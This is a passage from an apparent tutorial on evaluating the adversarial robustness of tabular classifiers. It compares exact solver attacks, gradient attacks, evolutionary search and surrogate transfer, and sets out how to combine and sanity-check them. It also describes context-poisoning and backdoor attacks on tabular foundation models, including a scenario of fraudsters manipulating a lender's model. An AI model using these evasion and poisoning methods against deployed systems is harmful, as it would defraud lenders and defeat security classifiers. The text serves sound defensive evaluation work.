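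Suppose two trees each add a score, and the lender refuses anyone whose total is above zero. The first tree adds 0.3 for an income below $49,000 and −0.2 otherwise. The second adds 0.3 for a utilisation above 60% and −0.2 otherwise. The applicant has an income of $48,000 and a utilisation of 62%. The last column gives the smallest change that reaches each combination. The size of a change is the larger of the changes to the two features, with income expressed as a share of $100,000.

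| Income | Utilisation | Total | Decision | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below $49,000 | above 60% | 0.6 | refused | 0 |
| $49,000 or more | above 60% | 0.1 | refused | 0.01 |
| below $49,000 | 60% or less | 0.1 | refused | 0.02 |
| $49,000 or more | 60% or less | −0.4 | approved | 0.02 |

The nearest approved row, with an income of $49,000 and a utilisation of 60%, is at a distance of 0.02. The table therefore proves that no adversarial row exists at ε = 0.01.

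Real ensembles are too large to list in this way. With 200 trees of 64 leaves each, there are about 10³⁶¹ combinations, although most contradict themselves by requiring, say, an income both below $40,000 and above $60,000. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, wrote the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a limit on the largest change, it looks roughly like this:

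minimise b, subject to

- |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ b for every feature j
- exactly one leaf is active in each tree
- each active leaf agrees with the splits on the path to it
- the scores of the active leaves add up to the wrong class.

A solver rules out large groups of combinations at once and returns the nearest adversarial row. Other linear conditions, such as "open accounts ≤ total accounts", are easy to add. It can also handle the instalment formula if the rate and term are fixed, because the instalment is then a constant multiple of the loan amount.

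If the solver reports that no solution exists, no permitted change fools the model, as *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) points out. This is stronger than any result from a search attack. According to the same paper, the solver can take up to an hour to produce one adversarial row, depending on the size of the model.

Because the problem is NP-hard, evaluators usually set a time limit. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) distinguishes three outcomes: the program finds an adversarial row, proves that none exists, or runs out of time. If a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test rows correctly, and the program finds adversarial versions of 400 of them, proves 450 safe and times out on 50, robust accuracy is between 0.45 and 0.50. The paper also describes Veritas, a faster method that replaces the general-purpose solver with a heuristic search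 through a graph of the ensemble.

**Leaf-based searches** save time by not proving that the adversarial row they find is the closest one. LT-Attack, from *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (2020), starts from a row that the model already misclassifies and records which leaf it reaches in each tree. Each leaf covers a range of values for some features, so the leaves define a box, and the point in the box nearest the original row is easy to calculate. The attack then changes one leaf at a time, keeps the change if the model still misclassifies points in the new box and the box is closer to the original row, and stops when no single change helps. It is fast partly because changing one leaf changes only one term in the total score, so it doesn't need to rerun the whole model. It can miss a closer row that requires changing two leaves together.

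Kantchelian and colleagues also built a faster attack based on finite differences, which fail in ZOO. Their attack computes the differences with an algorithm designed for tree ensembles. They found boosted trees and random forests for digit recognition "extremely susceptible to evasions".

An evaluator can use an exact attack to measure what a search attack missed. Suppose 540 of 1,000 rows survive Square Attack. Running the exact attack's solver on a random 50 of them takes about two days at worst. If it finds adversarial examples for 20, then about 40% of the survivors are vulnerable, and the estimate of robust accuracy falls from 0.54 to 0.54 × 0.60 = 0.32, with a standard error of about 0.04. The comparison is valid only if both attacks use the same budget and constraints.

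Square Attack is most likely to fail on rows where several features must move before the output changes at all. If ten features must each move in one particular direction, a random draw of directions has a 1 in 1,024 chance of succeeding, and 150 independent draws have about a 14% chance of at least one success, whereas the solver's success doesn't depend on random draws.

### Tabular foundation models

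Tabular foundation models are neural networks, so gradient attacks apply to them. With each prediction, they also take a set of labelled rows as input, called the context. A gradient attack has to use the same context, because a different context changes the function that the model computes.

Djilani and colleagues (accepted at IEEE SaTML 2026) tested TabPFNv2 and TabICL with a context of up to 10,000 rows. They assumed an attacker who knows the weights and the context but can't alter either. They ran CAPGD, CAA and an "identity attack", which leaves every row unchanged to measure how many critical-class rows the model misses without any attack. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

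| Model | Dataset | Identity | CAPGD | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | LCLD (credit) | 59.7 | 22.4 | 9.0 |
| TabPFNv2 | URL (phishing) | 97.1 | 47.6 | 25.2 |
| TabPFNv2 | WiDS (intensive care) | 70.7 | 49.2 | 30.8 |
| TabICL | LCLD | 59.6 | 18.5 | 10.2 |
| TabICL | URL | 96.7 | 82.9 | 20.2 |
| TabICL | WiDS | 75.5 | 38.2 | 30.5 |

The baseline matters most for credit, where both models miss about 40% of the bad loans before any attack.

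CAPGD alone would have been misleading on phishing data, where TabICL's robust accuracy was 82.9% under CAPGD but 20.2% after MOEVA attacked the remaining rows. MOEVA's search was also unfinished at the 100 generations used in the table. For both models, robust accuracy on this data more than halved when the limit rose from 50 to 200 generations. More CAPGD iterations made little difference, so an evaluator with extra time should use it to run MOEVA for more generations.

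The foundation models were somewhere in the middle for robustness, although the paper concludes that they are significantly more vulnerable than specialised models. On both credit and phishing data, four of the seven specialised models did worse than either foundation model. On credit data, RLN fell to 0.0% and TabNet to 0.3%. The paper's conclusion does hold against STG, the most robust network overall, which kept 52.6% on credit data.

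Djilani and colleagues switched off part of the usual averaging by using one preprocessed version of the data instead of the default four. This barely changed clean accuracy, but its effect under attack is unknown. Context size mattered in one case, where TabPFNv2's robust accuracy on credit data fell sharply as the context grew from 1,000 to 10,000 rows. A robustness score for a foundation model should therefore come with a description of its context.

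### Changing the context instead of the row

The model's prediction is h(x | C), where x is the row to classify and C is the context. The attacks described so far change x. An attacker who can change C may affect the predictions for many rows at once.

Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, designed such changes by first working out how the models use their context. TabPFNv2 behaves roughly like a weighted vote:

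P(class k) ≈ Σ aᵢ, summed over the context rows i with label k,

where aᵢ is the attention that the model pays to row i. Suppose the applicant's prediction depends on three earlier loans. Two ended in default and have weights of 0.55 and 0.15, and the third was repaid and has a weight of 0.30. The vote for default is 0.70. Changing the label of the first loan lowers it to 0.15. TabICLv2, a later version of TabICL, works differently. It averages the internal representations of each class and picks the class whose average is nearest.

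Hub poison flips the labels of context rows that lie close to many others, because those rows influence many votes. Rank warp replaces each value with its rank in the column, which keeps the order but discards the distances between values. XGBoost and the ordinary neural network were trained from scratch on the altered data. On 24 datasets, these changes reduced accuracy by the following numbers of percentage points.

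| Model | Rank warp | Hub poison |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 8.0 | 3.9 |
| TabICLv2 | 10.1 | 3.3 |
| Mitra (another foundation model) | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| XGBoost | 7.6 | 4.8 |
| Neural network | 4.3 | 2.8 |

On 16 datasets with at least one categorical column, rank warp lowered the performance of TabPFNv2 by 17.2 points and TabICLv2 by 21.0, while hub poison lowered it by 2.4 and 2.8. The rank-warp figures are imprecise, with 95% intervals of about 7 to 29 points for TabPFNv2 and 10 to 35 for TabICLv2.

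Biloš and colleagues argue that foundation models are uniquely sensitive to these changes because of how they process their context. The comparison with the neural network is consistent with this, but XGBoost lost almost as much performance as TabPFNv2 under rank warp and more than either model under hub poison. The mixed-type results cover only the two foundation models, so we can't tell from them whether the larger losses are specific to foundation models.

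XGBoost's drop in performance under rank warp is also odd. A tree uses only the order of values, so replacing them with ranks should hardly affect it. Cube warp, another order-preserving change in the same study, did not hurt XGBoost's performance. Rank warp most likely altered the context and test rows in different ways. If the ranks came from each set separately, for example, a median income would have rank 400 in a context of 800 rows and rank 100 in a test set of 200. That mismatch would hurt almost any model, so the rank warp result is better evidence of sensitivity to inconsistent data than of a weakness that an attacker could use.

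A more realistic attacker adds or alters a few context rows. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, using network traffic and a context of 2,000 rows. They put an artificial pattern of extreme values into ten malicious rows and labelled them harmless. When they added the same pattern to malicious test rows, TabPFN-2.5 classified 95.9% of those rows as harmless and TabICL classified 99.7% as harmless. Choosing which genuine, correctly labelled rows entered the context had almost no effect, even when the attacker chose 20% of those rows for being close to the other class.

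XGBoost's rate was 0%, but only because Nassiri and colleagues trained it on the clean rows. They cite earlier work that planted strong backdoors in XGBoost through its training data, so the result does not show that XGBoost is safer.

Whether context attacks belong in an evaluation depends on who supplies the context. The loan applicant can change only her own form. But if the lender adds recent loans to the context every month, a group of fraudsters could take out ten small loans and repay them to influence later decisions. An evaluator should report this risk separately from robust accuracy, because a model can resist changes to the query row and still fail when ten context rows are wrong.

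### Attacking a copy of the model

When a model has no usable gradient, the evaluator can train a copy that has one. The technique is called surrogate transfer, and Nassiri and colleagues used it on TabPFN-2.5, TabICL and XGBoost:

1. Query the target model on unchanged rows and record its probabilities.
2. Train a small neural network to reproduce them. Theirs had two layers of 128 units and trained for 60 epochs.
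3. Run a gradient attack on the copy. They used 50 steps of PGD with momentum.
4. Replay the changed rows against the target and count only those that fool the target.

A common loss for training the copy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ),

where p is the target's probability for each class and q is the copy's. If the target gives the applicant a 0.53 probability of default, a copy that gives 0.50 has a divergence of 0.002, and one that gives 0.60 has 0.010.

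This can work on trees because the copy is smooth. In a network trained on the one-split tree, the probability of default usually falls gradually over a range of incomes around $50,000. The network's derivative at $48,000 may then point towards a higher income, where ZOO's estimate was zero.

**Measuring agreement.** The copy and the target gave the same prediction on about 98% to 99% of clean rows, but this is weak evidence that their boundaries match, because the targets were themselves more than 99% accurate. Any two models with 99% accuracy agree on at least 98% of rows, even if they learned independently and their boundaries lie in different places. Agreement on the attacked rows is more useful. If the attack fools the copy on 800 rows and only 320 of these also fool the target, the attack on the copy worked and the weak point is the match between the two models. If it fools the copy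 on only 50 rows, the gradient attack itself needs attention first.

The evaluator can also skip the training and replay rows from an attack on another model for the same task. Djilani and colleagues did this for every pair of their nine models. Rows that satisfy the constraints still satisfy them when replayed, because the constraints depend on the data, not the model. On credit data, rows that CAA computed against the VIME network reduced the random forest's robust accuracy to 6.5%, while running CAA directly on the forest reduced it only to 27.5%. The direct attack therefore missed adversarial rows that would have lowered robust accuracy by at least another 21 points. TabICL's robust accuracy was also slightly lower against rows from VIME (8.8%) than against the direct attack.

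The results of a transfer attack depend heavily on the source model. Rows computed against STG left the same random forest at 55.4%. On phishing data, no transferred rows brought the forest below 76.3%, while the direct attack brought it to 48.3%. Transfer is easy to add to a direct attack, but a failed transfer attack is very weak evidence that a model is robust.

For foundation models, the copy can be the same model with a different context. The figures below are robust accuracies in percent, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

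| Target | 10% of the target's context | Other rows from the same data | Exact context |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2, LCLD | 46.0 | 32.6 | 9.2 |
| TabICL, LCLD | 43.4 | 27.9 | 10.1 |
| TabPFNv2, WiDS | 36.9 | 35.4 | 30.8 |
| TabICL, WiDS | 50.4 | 40.3 | 30.5 |

According to the paper's numbers on credit data, the exact context works much better for the attacker than a fresh sample of rows, contrary to the paper's text. Evaluators should therefore use the exact context to measure the worst case. To estimate what an outsider could do, they should draw a separate context and repeat the test with several draws, since the results on credit data varied by up to 12 points.

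### Which attacks suit which model

| Kind of model | Start with | Then add | Weak evidence if used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | CAPGD, or Auto-PGD if there are no relations between features | MOEVA or Square Attack on the surviving rows | CPGD, LowProFool |
| XGBoost or random forest, simple constraints | Square Attack with valid category changes | replayed rows from a neural network; an exact attack on a sample of survivors | ZOO with narrow probes |
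| XGBoost or random forest, relations between features | MOEVA | replayed rows from a constrained attack on a neural network; an exact attack if the relations are linear | any attack that ignores the relations |
| Tabular foundation model | CAPGD with the exact context | MOEVA with at least 200 generations; context attacks, reported separately, if outsiders can supply rows | CAPGD alone |
| Unknown model that returns probabilities | Square Attack or MOEVA | surrogate transfer | surrogate transfer |
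| Unknown model that returns only labels | HopSkipJump, or trying every small edit if most features are categorical | surrogate transfer with a copy trained on labels | HopSkipJump with few samples on a wide table |

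## Assembling the set of attacks and justifying it

Most evaluations run more than one attack, so the final score depends on which attacks are in the set and how the evaluator combines their results.

### The per-row worst case

If one attack breaks a row, the row is unsafe, however many other attacks failed on it. The per-row worst case is robust accuracy when a row counts as safe only if every attack in the set fails on it. For n test rows,

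per-row worst case = (1/n) Σᵢ cᵢ · Πₐ (1 − sᵢₐ).

Here cᵢ is 1 if the model classifies row i correctly before any attack and 0 otherwise. The value sᵢₐ is 1 if attack a finds a valid row that the model misclassifies within the budget, and 0 otherwise. The product runs over all attacks in the set, so a single successful attack makes it zero.

Simonetto and colleagues report the following results for the VIME network on URL, the phishing dataset. CAPGD is their gradient attack and MOEVA is the evolutionary search attack.

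| Attacks run | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 92.5% |
| CAPGD | 56.3% |
| MOEVA | 56.5% |
| CAPGD, then MOEVA on the surviving rows | 49.5% |

Out of 1,000 phishing rows, CAPGD breaks 362, MOEVA breaks 360, and running both breaks 430. CAPGD therefore breaks about 70 rows that MOEVA misses, and MOEVA breaks about 68 that CAPGD misses. Running only one of them would leave about 7% of all rows counted as safe when the other attack can break them.

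AURORA, the tool in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, combines attacks in two other ways. Its standard scenario aggregates over all attacks, and its worst-case scenario uses only the most effective attack for each goal. The table shows similar rules applied to VIME, with a plain average as the aggregate. BF* is the graph search attack, and CPGD and LowProFool are the two weak gradient attacks.

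| Set | Average | Strongest single attack | Per-row worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPGD, MOEVA | 56.4% | 56.3% | 49.5% |
| the same, plus BF* | 68.3% | 56.3% | 49.2% to 49.5% |
| the same, plus CPGD and LowProFool | 77.6% | 56.3% | 49.2% to 49.5% |

Adding three weak attacks raises the average by 21 points, although the model hasn't changed. Adding an attack can only lower the per-row worst case or leave it the same, so nobody can improve it by adding weak attacks.

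To calculate the per-row worst case, the evaluator has to save the outcome for each row under each attack. Separate scores for each attack only give a range. For example, based on VIME's scores under CAPGD and MOEVA, the worst case could be anywhere from 20.3%, if the attacks broke entirely different rows, to 56.3%, if CAPGD broke every row that MOEVA did.

### AutoAttack and CAA

The usual example of a fixed, varied set is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020 for image classifiers. It contains their gradient attack Auto-PGD with two different losses, an attack called FAB that searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. A model counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail. Evaluators of tabular models can follow the same principle, but they can't simply reuse these four attacks, because none of them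 handles relations between features.

CAA (Constrained Adaptive Attack) applies the same principle to tables with two attacks:

1. Set aside the rows that the model already misclassifies.
2. Run CAPGD on the rest.
3. Count a success if the changed row satisfies the constraints, fools the model and lies within ε of the original.
4. Run MOEVA on the rows where CAPGD failed, and apply the same check.
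5. Count the remaining rows as robust.

MOEVA starts again from the original row, so it doesn't build on anything CAPGD found.

Simonetto and colleagues chose CAPGD and MOEVA by comparing which rows each attack broke across four datasets and five networks. Of the rows that only one of the three attacks broke, CAPGD broke 477, MOEVA broke 953, and BF* broke 5. They left BF* out because five rows did not justify its running time. If they pooled five random seeds, as they did when comparing gradient attacks, MOEVA failed on CAPGD's 477 rows in every run. In that case, an unlucky seed would not explain the failures, though a longer search might still break some of those rows.

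The totals suggest that MOEVA is about twice as useful as CAPGD, but this depends on the dataset. The next table uses the published robust accuracies to estimate the percentage of tested rows that each attack broke and the other missed, averaged over the five networks.

| Dataset | Only CAPGD | Only MOEVA |
|---|---|---|
| URL (phishing) | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| LCLD (credit) | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| WiDS (intensive care) | 8.6 | 2.1 |
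| CTU (botnet traffic) | 0.0 | 30.8 |

Outside CTU, CAPGD alone reduced robust accuracy more than MOEVA alone in 10 of 15 cases. This doesn't fit the paper's premise that gradient attacks on tables are faster but less successful than search attacks.

The abstract reports that CAA outperformed all existing attacks in 17 of 20 cases, but in the results table it has the lowest robust accuracy in 14, ties with MOEVA in 5, and loses to BF* by 0.6 points in one (the STG network on credit data). These counts are also weak evidence for combining attacks, because a row that CAPGD breaks stays broken whatever MOEVA does afterwards. The size of the gain is more informative. CAA lowered robust accuracy by a median of 1.0 point compared with the better of its two components. The largest gain was 6.8 points, for VIME on URL, the example above.

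That modest gain fits the conclusion of Dyrmishi and colleagues that there is limited evidence that combined attacks consistently beat strong single ones. The better argument for running both CAPGD and MOEVA is that an evaluator doesn't know in advance which will be stronger. An evaluator who ran only MOEVA would have overestimated robust accuracy by up to 21.7 points (for VIME on credit data), and one who ran only CAPGD by up to 96.1 points.

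### Are search attacks redundant when gradients are available?

Rajhans and Khawarev left Square Attack out of their neural network tests because they considered attacks with exact gradients strictly stronger. The 96.1-point case directly tests that reasoning, because it concerns TabNet, a neural network, on botnet traffic, where CAPGD had exact gradients and the search attacks had none.

| Attack | Robust accuracy of TabNet on CTU |
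|---|---|
| none | 96.1% |
| CAPGD | 96.1% |
| BF* | 13.0% |
| MOEVA | 0.0% |

Every row that the model classified correctly had a valid adversarial version within the budget, but an evaluator who relied on CAPGD would have reported that no attack could break the model.

The likely cause is the 360 relations between features in CTU. PGD had likewise fooled a network on botnet data without producing any valid rows. BF* doesn't support relations either, yet most of the rows it produced for TabNet were valid. It makes one edit at a time, so it probably breaks fewer relations than an attack that changes hundreds of features at once.

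More gradient steps are unlikely to help. When Simonetto and colleagues raised CAPGD from 10 to 100 iterations within CAA, the accuracy of TabTransformer and STG on CTU stayed at 95.3%. The same test is uninformative for TabNet because MOEVA succeeds on every row regardless of the number of CAPGD iterations.

Gradient attacks aren't redundant either. On credit data, VIME's robust accuracy was 2.6% under CAPGD and 24.1% under MOEVA. The redundancy claim holds for ZOO, which estimates a gradient, but not for attacks that search without estimating one.

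### What each reason for choosing an attack supports

Studies give several kinds of reason for their choice of attacks, and these support different conclusions.

| Reason | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The attacks use different mechanisms | They may fail on different rows | Whether they do on this model |
| Tests show that they break different rows | Including both, for similar models and data | Whether the result holds for a new model or a longer run |
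| The attack needs only queries | Testing trees, or an attacker without the weights | The worst case for a model with gradients |
| The changes are hard to notice | Testing a system in which people review rows | How many rows are vulnerable at the full budget |
| The attack is familiar or has public code | Comparison with earlier papers | Whether the attack is strong |

Of the 19 gradient attacks on tabular models that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 13 are based on image attacks. These are mostly PGD, its predecessor I-FGSM, JSMA (which uses derivatives to pick influential features) and the Carlini & Wagner attack (C&W), which looks for a small change that makes the model misclassify the input. Two attacks with different names can therefore work in much the same way. For example, CAPGD and CaFA are both based on PGD and differ mainly in how they handle constraints. A set that contains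 both tests two kinds of constraint handling but only one way of searching for adversarial rows.

The review also counts 21 attacks with public code out of 61. Its tables list them by type:

| Type | Attacks in the tables | With public code |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 19 | 9 |
| Gradient-free | 21 | 6 |
| Learning-based | 14 | 2 |
| Hybrid | 6 | 4 |

These add up to 60, while the category counts in the review's text add up to 63, so the shares are approximate. The tables also list the graph search by Kireev and colleagues as having no public code, but Simonetto and colleagues ran a public implementation of BF* and cite the same group for it. Still, an evaluator who uses whatever is available will probably have more gradient attacks than attacks of any other type. It is better to state this practical constraint than to present the resulting set as a representative sample of attacks.

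Learning-based attacks train a model, usually a generative adversarial network, to generate adversarial rows. According to Dyrmishi and colleagues, only one study has compared several such generators directly, and most of them performed worse than the best gradient and search attacks. This is a reasonable argument for leaving these attacks out of a first evaluation, though it rests on very little evidence.

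**Black-box access.** AURORA requires every attack to attempt every row, keep the rows in order, respect feature constraints and offer a targeted version that aims for a chosen class. It also prioritizes attacks that need no access to the model's internals, and only one of its five attacks, C&W, uses gradients. This lets the tool test tree ensembles and models that can only be queried through an interface.

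None of these requirements concerns how many rows an attack breaks, or whether it breaks rows that other attacks miss. Keeping the rows in order, for example, lets evaluators measure the distance between each original row and its altered version. The requirement for a targeted version could exclude strong attacks, because Dyrmishi and colleagues list CAPGD, MOEVA and CAA as untargeted only. The requirement is redundant when there are only two classes, as in most tabular studies.

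**Success and conspicuousness.** *TabAttackBench* screens image benchmarks for attacks that apply to tables and assume full access to the model. It selects FGSM, PGD, BIM (similar to PGD but without the random start), DeepFool and C&W, with Gaussian noise as a baseline, and tests them on 11 datasets with logistic regression and three neural networks.

All five attacks in the benchmark use gradients, so it can't show what a search attack would add. Some of the gradient attacks add little to each other. On the Higgs dataset, for example, FGSM, BIM and PGD had nearly identical success curves as the budget grew.

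The benchmark combines the success rate with an imperceptibility score, which is low if the changes are hard to notice. It counts an attack as effective if its success rate is above 0.659, the highest rate that noise reached, and as imperceptible if its score is below 0.181, the lowest score that noise reached. DeepFool mostly met both conditions. FGSM, BIM and PGD were effective but not imperceptible, and C&W was imperceptible but often failed.

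By the formula in the paper, the success rate includes rows that the model misclassified before the attack, which affects how far the ranking can justify a choice of attacks. Logistic regression on the Higgs dataset has an accuracy of 63.7%, so the success rate against it is already 36.3% at a budget of zero.

The imperceptibility score is a harmonic mean of four measures: the distance from the original, the share of features changed, how often the new row is an outlier, and how much the attack changes features that normally vary little. The smallest value dominates a harmonic mean, and low values are good here, so one very low value can offset three high ones. The paper intends the mean to penalize weaknesses, which it would do if high values were good. An attack with values of 0.02, 0.69, 0.69 and 0.69 has a harmonic mean of 0.07, while one with 0.20 on all four has 0.20. The first attack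 scores better despite being far more conspicuous on three of the four measures. Reporting the four measures separately is safer.

DeepFool's low conspicuousness score is a good reason to include it when loan officers review applications by hand. When software alone makes the decision, an attacker gains nothing by using less than the full budget, so the stronger attack is the better choice.

### Running the cheap attack first

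Let t₁ be the time a fast attack needs for all rows, t₂ the time a slow attack needs for all rows, and f the share of rows that survive the fast attack. If the slow attack then runs only on the survivors, the total time is about

T = t₁ + f · t₂.

For VIME on phishing data, f is 56.3 / 92.5 = 0.61, CAPGD takes 2 seconds and MOEVA takes 70 seconds. The formula gives 2 + 0.61 × 70 ≈ 45 seconds, and Simonetto and colleagues measured 51 seconds. Their other timings allow the same check (all times are in seconds).

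| Network, dataset | CAPGD | MOEVA | f | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer, URL | 1 | 75 | 0.12 | 10 | 17 |
| STG, URL | 2 | 90 | 0.78 | 72 | 73 |
| RLN, LCLD | 1 | 50 | 0.003 | 1 | 10 |
| TabTransformer, LCLD | 5 | 124 | 0.39 | 53 | 83 |
| TabNet, WiDS | 5 | 77 | 0.13 | 15 | 25 |
| VIME, CTU | 4 | 107 | 1.00 | 111 | 116 |
| TabNet, CTU | 7 | 157 | 1.00 | 164 | 182 |

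The prediction is too low in all 20 cases, by 1 to 30 seconds, with a median of about 8. Part of the running time clearly doesn't shrink with the number of rows. CAPGD broke nearly every row for RLN on credit data, yet the sequence still took 10 seconds. Checking validity and starting MOEVA probably account for some of that time.

If c is this fixed cost, the sequence is faster than the slow attack alone when

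t₁ + c < (1 − f) · t₂.

On CTU, CAPGD broke no rows, so f was 1 and the sequence took 8% to 16% longer than MOEVA alone. The fast attack also saves less time on robust models in general, because more rows survive it. An evaluator testing a defended model should plan for nearly the full running time of the slow attack.

Of two attacks, the one with the smaller t / p should go first, where t is the time the attack takes and p is the share of rows it breaks on its own. For VIME on phishing data, t / p is about 5 seconds for CAPGD, 180 seconds for MOEVA and 10,000 seconds for BF*.

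When attacks run in sequence, MOEVA isn't run on the rows that CAPGD has already broken, so the results don't show how many of those rows MOEVA would also have broken. To measure this overlap, the evaluator needs to run every attack on every row of a sample.

### Adding and dropping attacks

An attack is worth including if it breaks enough rows that the rest of the set misses, relative to its cost. The unit of cost depends on the question. Seconds suit an evaluator with a fixed amount of computing time, while queries suit a test of an attacker whose access is limited. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that only 18 of 53 studies address efficiency at all and that there is no standard measure, so it helps to record both. The choice can then follow these steps:

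1. Draw about 300 rows that the model classifies correctly. Run every candidate attack on all of them, with the same budget and constraints.
2. For each row and attack, record whether the attack succeeded and what it cost.
3. Choose the attack that breaks the most rows per second.
4. Remove the rows it broke, recalculate the rates on the remaining rows, and add the best remaining candidate. Treat a longer run of an attack already in the set as a candidate too.
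5. Stop when no affordable candidate breaks more than a share of rows chosen in advance, such as 1%.
6. Run the chosen attacks in sequence on the full test set.

The sample size matters most when an attack breaks no new rows. If it breaks none out of n, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true share of rows it newly breaks is about 3 / n. That limit is 1% for 300 rows and 3% for 100.

The published figures for VIME on phishing data show how the rates compare. We estimated the times for longer MOEVA runs by assuming that time is proportional to the number of generations, and the BF* time by assuming that it is proportional to the number of rows.

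| Step | Further rows broken (percentage points) | Further time | Points per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPGD on all rows | 36.2 | 2 s | 18 |
| MOEVA on the survivors, 100 generations | 6.8 | 49 s | 0.14 |
| MOEVA, another 100 generations | 14.8 | about 49 s | 0.30 |
| MOEVA, another 800 generations | 6.2 | about 390 s | 0.016 |
| BF* on the survivors of CAPGD and 100 generations of MOEVA | at most 0.3 | about 17 s | at most 0.018 |

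After the first 100 generations, running MOEVA for longer is a much better use of time than adding BF*. The second 100 generations broke more than twice as many rows as the first 100, so returns don't always shrink as a search continues.

Dropping a search attack after a short run is therefore risky. For RLN on botnet traffic, 100 generations of MOEVA lowered robust accuracy only from 97.8% to 94.0%, and an evaluator might have concluded that the attack wasn't worth running. Robust accuracy fell to 24.1% at 200 generations and 0.0% at 1,000. Before dropping a search attack, the evaluator should at least double the length of the run on the sample and see whether the attack starts to break rows.

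An evaluator who compares several models should also use the same set for all of them. Dropping CAPGD on botnet traffic would save only 4 to 9 seconds per network, and would leave the set without a gradient attack if the next model were vulnerable to one. It therefore makes sense to keep at least one strong attack from each applicable family and to use the rates to decide on further attacks and longer runs.

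### A model justification

A short paragraph is enough to justify a set, provided it names the attacker, gives a reason for each attack, reports the overlap and explains what the evaluator left out. The following example uses the published figures for VIME on phishing data:

The attacker knows the model's weights and all 14 relations between features, and may change a row by an L2 distance of up to 0.5. The evaluators ran CAPGD, which follows the model's gradient, and MOEVA, which evolves a population of rows without using gradients. Both enforce the relations. With 100 generations of MOEVA, robust accuracy was 56.3% under CAPGD alone, 56.5% under MOEVA alone and 49.5% when a row had to withstand both, so each attack broke about 7% of all rows that the other did not. Extending MOEVA to 1,000 generations lowered robust accuracy under both attacks to 28.5%, which is the headline result. The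 evaluators left out BF* because it broke only 0.3% of rows on its own, and CPGD and LowProFool because CAPGD broke every row that they broke. They did not test learning-based attacks or prove that any row is safe, so 28.5% is an upper bound on robustness to this attacker.

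## Checking that each attack worked

When an attack breaks few rows, the model may be robust, or the attack may have failed for a technical reason. Six checks, most of them from work on images, help an evaluator tell which. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* lists mistakes that had invalidated published evaluations. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) developed six automatic measurements to detect several of these mistakes. When they repeated the original evaluations of seven image defences, robust accuracy ranged from 32% to 95%. After they fixed the problems that the measurements had flagged, no defence had a robust accuracy above 9%.

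If an attack fails any check, the evaluator should fix it or explain the failure before reporting its score. Even when every attack passes, the results don't prove that the model is robust.

### Unchanged rows reproduce clean accuracy

Before the attack, the evaluator should send unchanged test rows through the whole attack pipeline with ε = 0 and compare each prediction with the model's ordinary one. Suppose the model normally classifies 900 of 1,000 rows correctly, but only 840 after the rows pass through the pipeline. Sixty rows would then count as broken without having been attacked. The usual causes are features scaled twice, columns in a different order or, for a tabular foundation model, a different context. Comparing individual predictions is safer than comparing accuracies, because predictions that change from right to wrong can be offset by others that change from wrong to right.

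Sending the same row twice also shows whether the model's output is partly random. Nassiri and colleagues did this for all their models and got identical predictions every time. If the predictions differ, the attack should average the loss over several model calls at each step.

For gradient attacks, Pintor and colleagues add two measurements on a sample of about ten rows. One flags a gradient that is zero or that the software can't compute. The other measures how much the loss L₀ of a row differs from the losses Lᵢ of s random neighbours:

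V = min(1, (1/s) Σ |L₀ − Lᵢ| / L₀)

They used 100 neighbours within a distance of 0.001 and flagged any V of at least 0.10, because a loss that varies that much over such a short distance gives unreliable directions. For the loan applicant, whose loss is 0.635, a move of 0.001 changes the loss by at most 0.0022, so V is below 0.004. A decision tree also passes this test, since close neighbours nearly always fall in the same leaf, but it fails the zero-gradient test, so both tests are necessary.

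### Success rises with the perturbation budget

Measured robust accuracy should never rise with ε. If it does, as it did for the STG network on credit data, the attack searched the larger space less well. Simonetto and colleagues ran CAA at four budgets. These are some of the robust accuracies, in percent:

| Network, dataset | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer, LCLD (credit) | 23.8 | 7.9 | 2.2 | 7.1 |
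| VIME, LCLD | 17.0 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| TabNet, WiDS (intensive care) | 29.4 | 5.3 | 1.9 | 5.2 |
| TabTransformer, CTU (botnet) | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.1 | 86.5 |
| STG, CTU | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |

Robust accuracy rose between ε = 1 and ε = 5 in five of the 20 cases, including the three at the top of the table, probably mostly because the search space grew while the number of iterations stayed the same. The evaluator can correct the curve by carrying successes forward, since a row broken at ε = 1 is also broken at ε = 5. With this correction, TabTransformer's robust accuracy on LCLD is at most 2.2% at the largest budget. The attack still needs a longer run there, because it may also have missed rows that are vulnerable only at the larger budget.

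A flat curve, like STG's on CTU, is a reason to run an attack with no distance limit. On images, such an attack should always succeed, because it could replace the picture with one from another class. Pintor and colleagues flag any model on which it fails for even one sampled image. They found such failures in all six published robust models they tested, and concluded that the evaluations of those models were unreliable.

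On tabular data, an unlimited attack can fail even when it works correctly. If the lender's model refused everyone under 21 and date of birth were fixed, no permitted change would get a 19-year-old a loan. To test for this, the evaluator can take a correctly classified row of the other class, copy all its changeable features into the attacked row, and repeat this with other such rows. If one of these copies is valid and fools the model, an adversarial row exists, and an unlimited attack that missed it is faulty. If several hundred copies all fail, the fixed features may determine the model's prediction for that row.

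### More iterations stop helping

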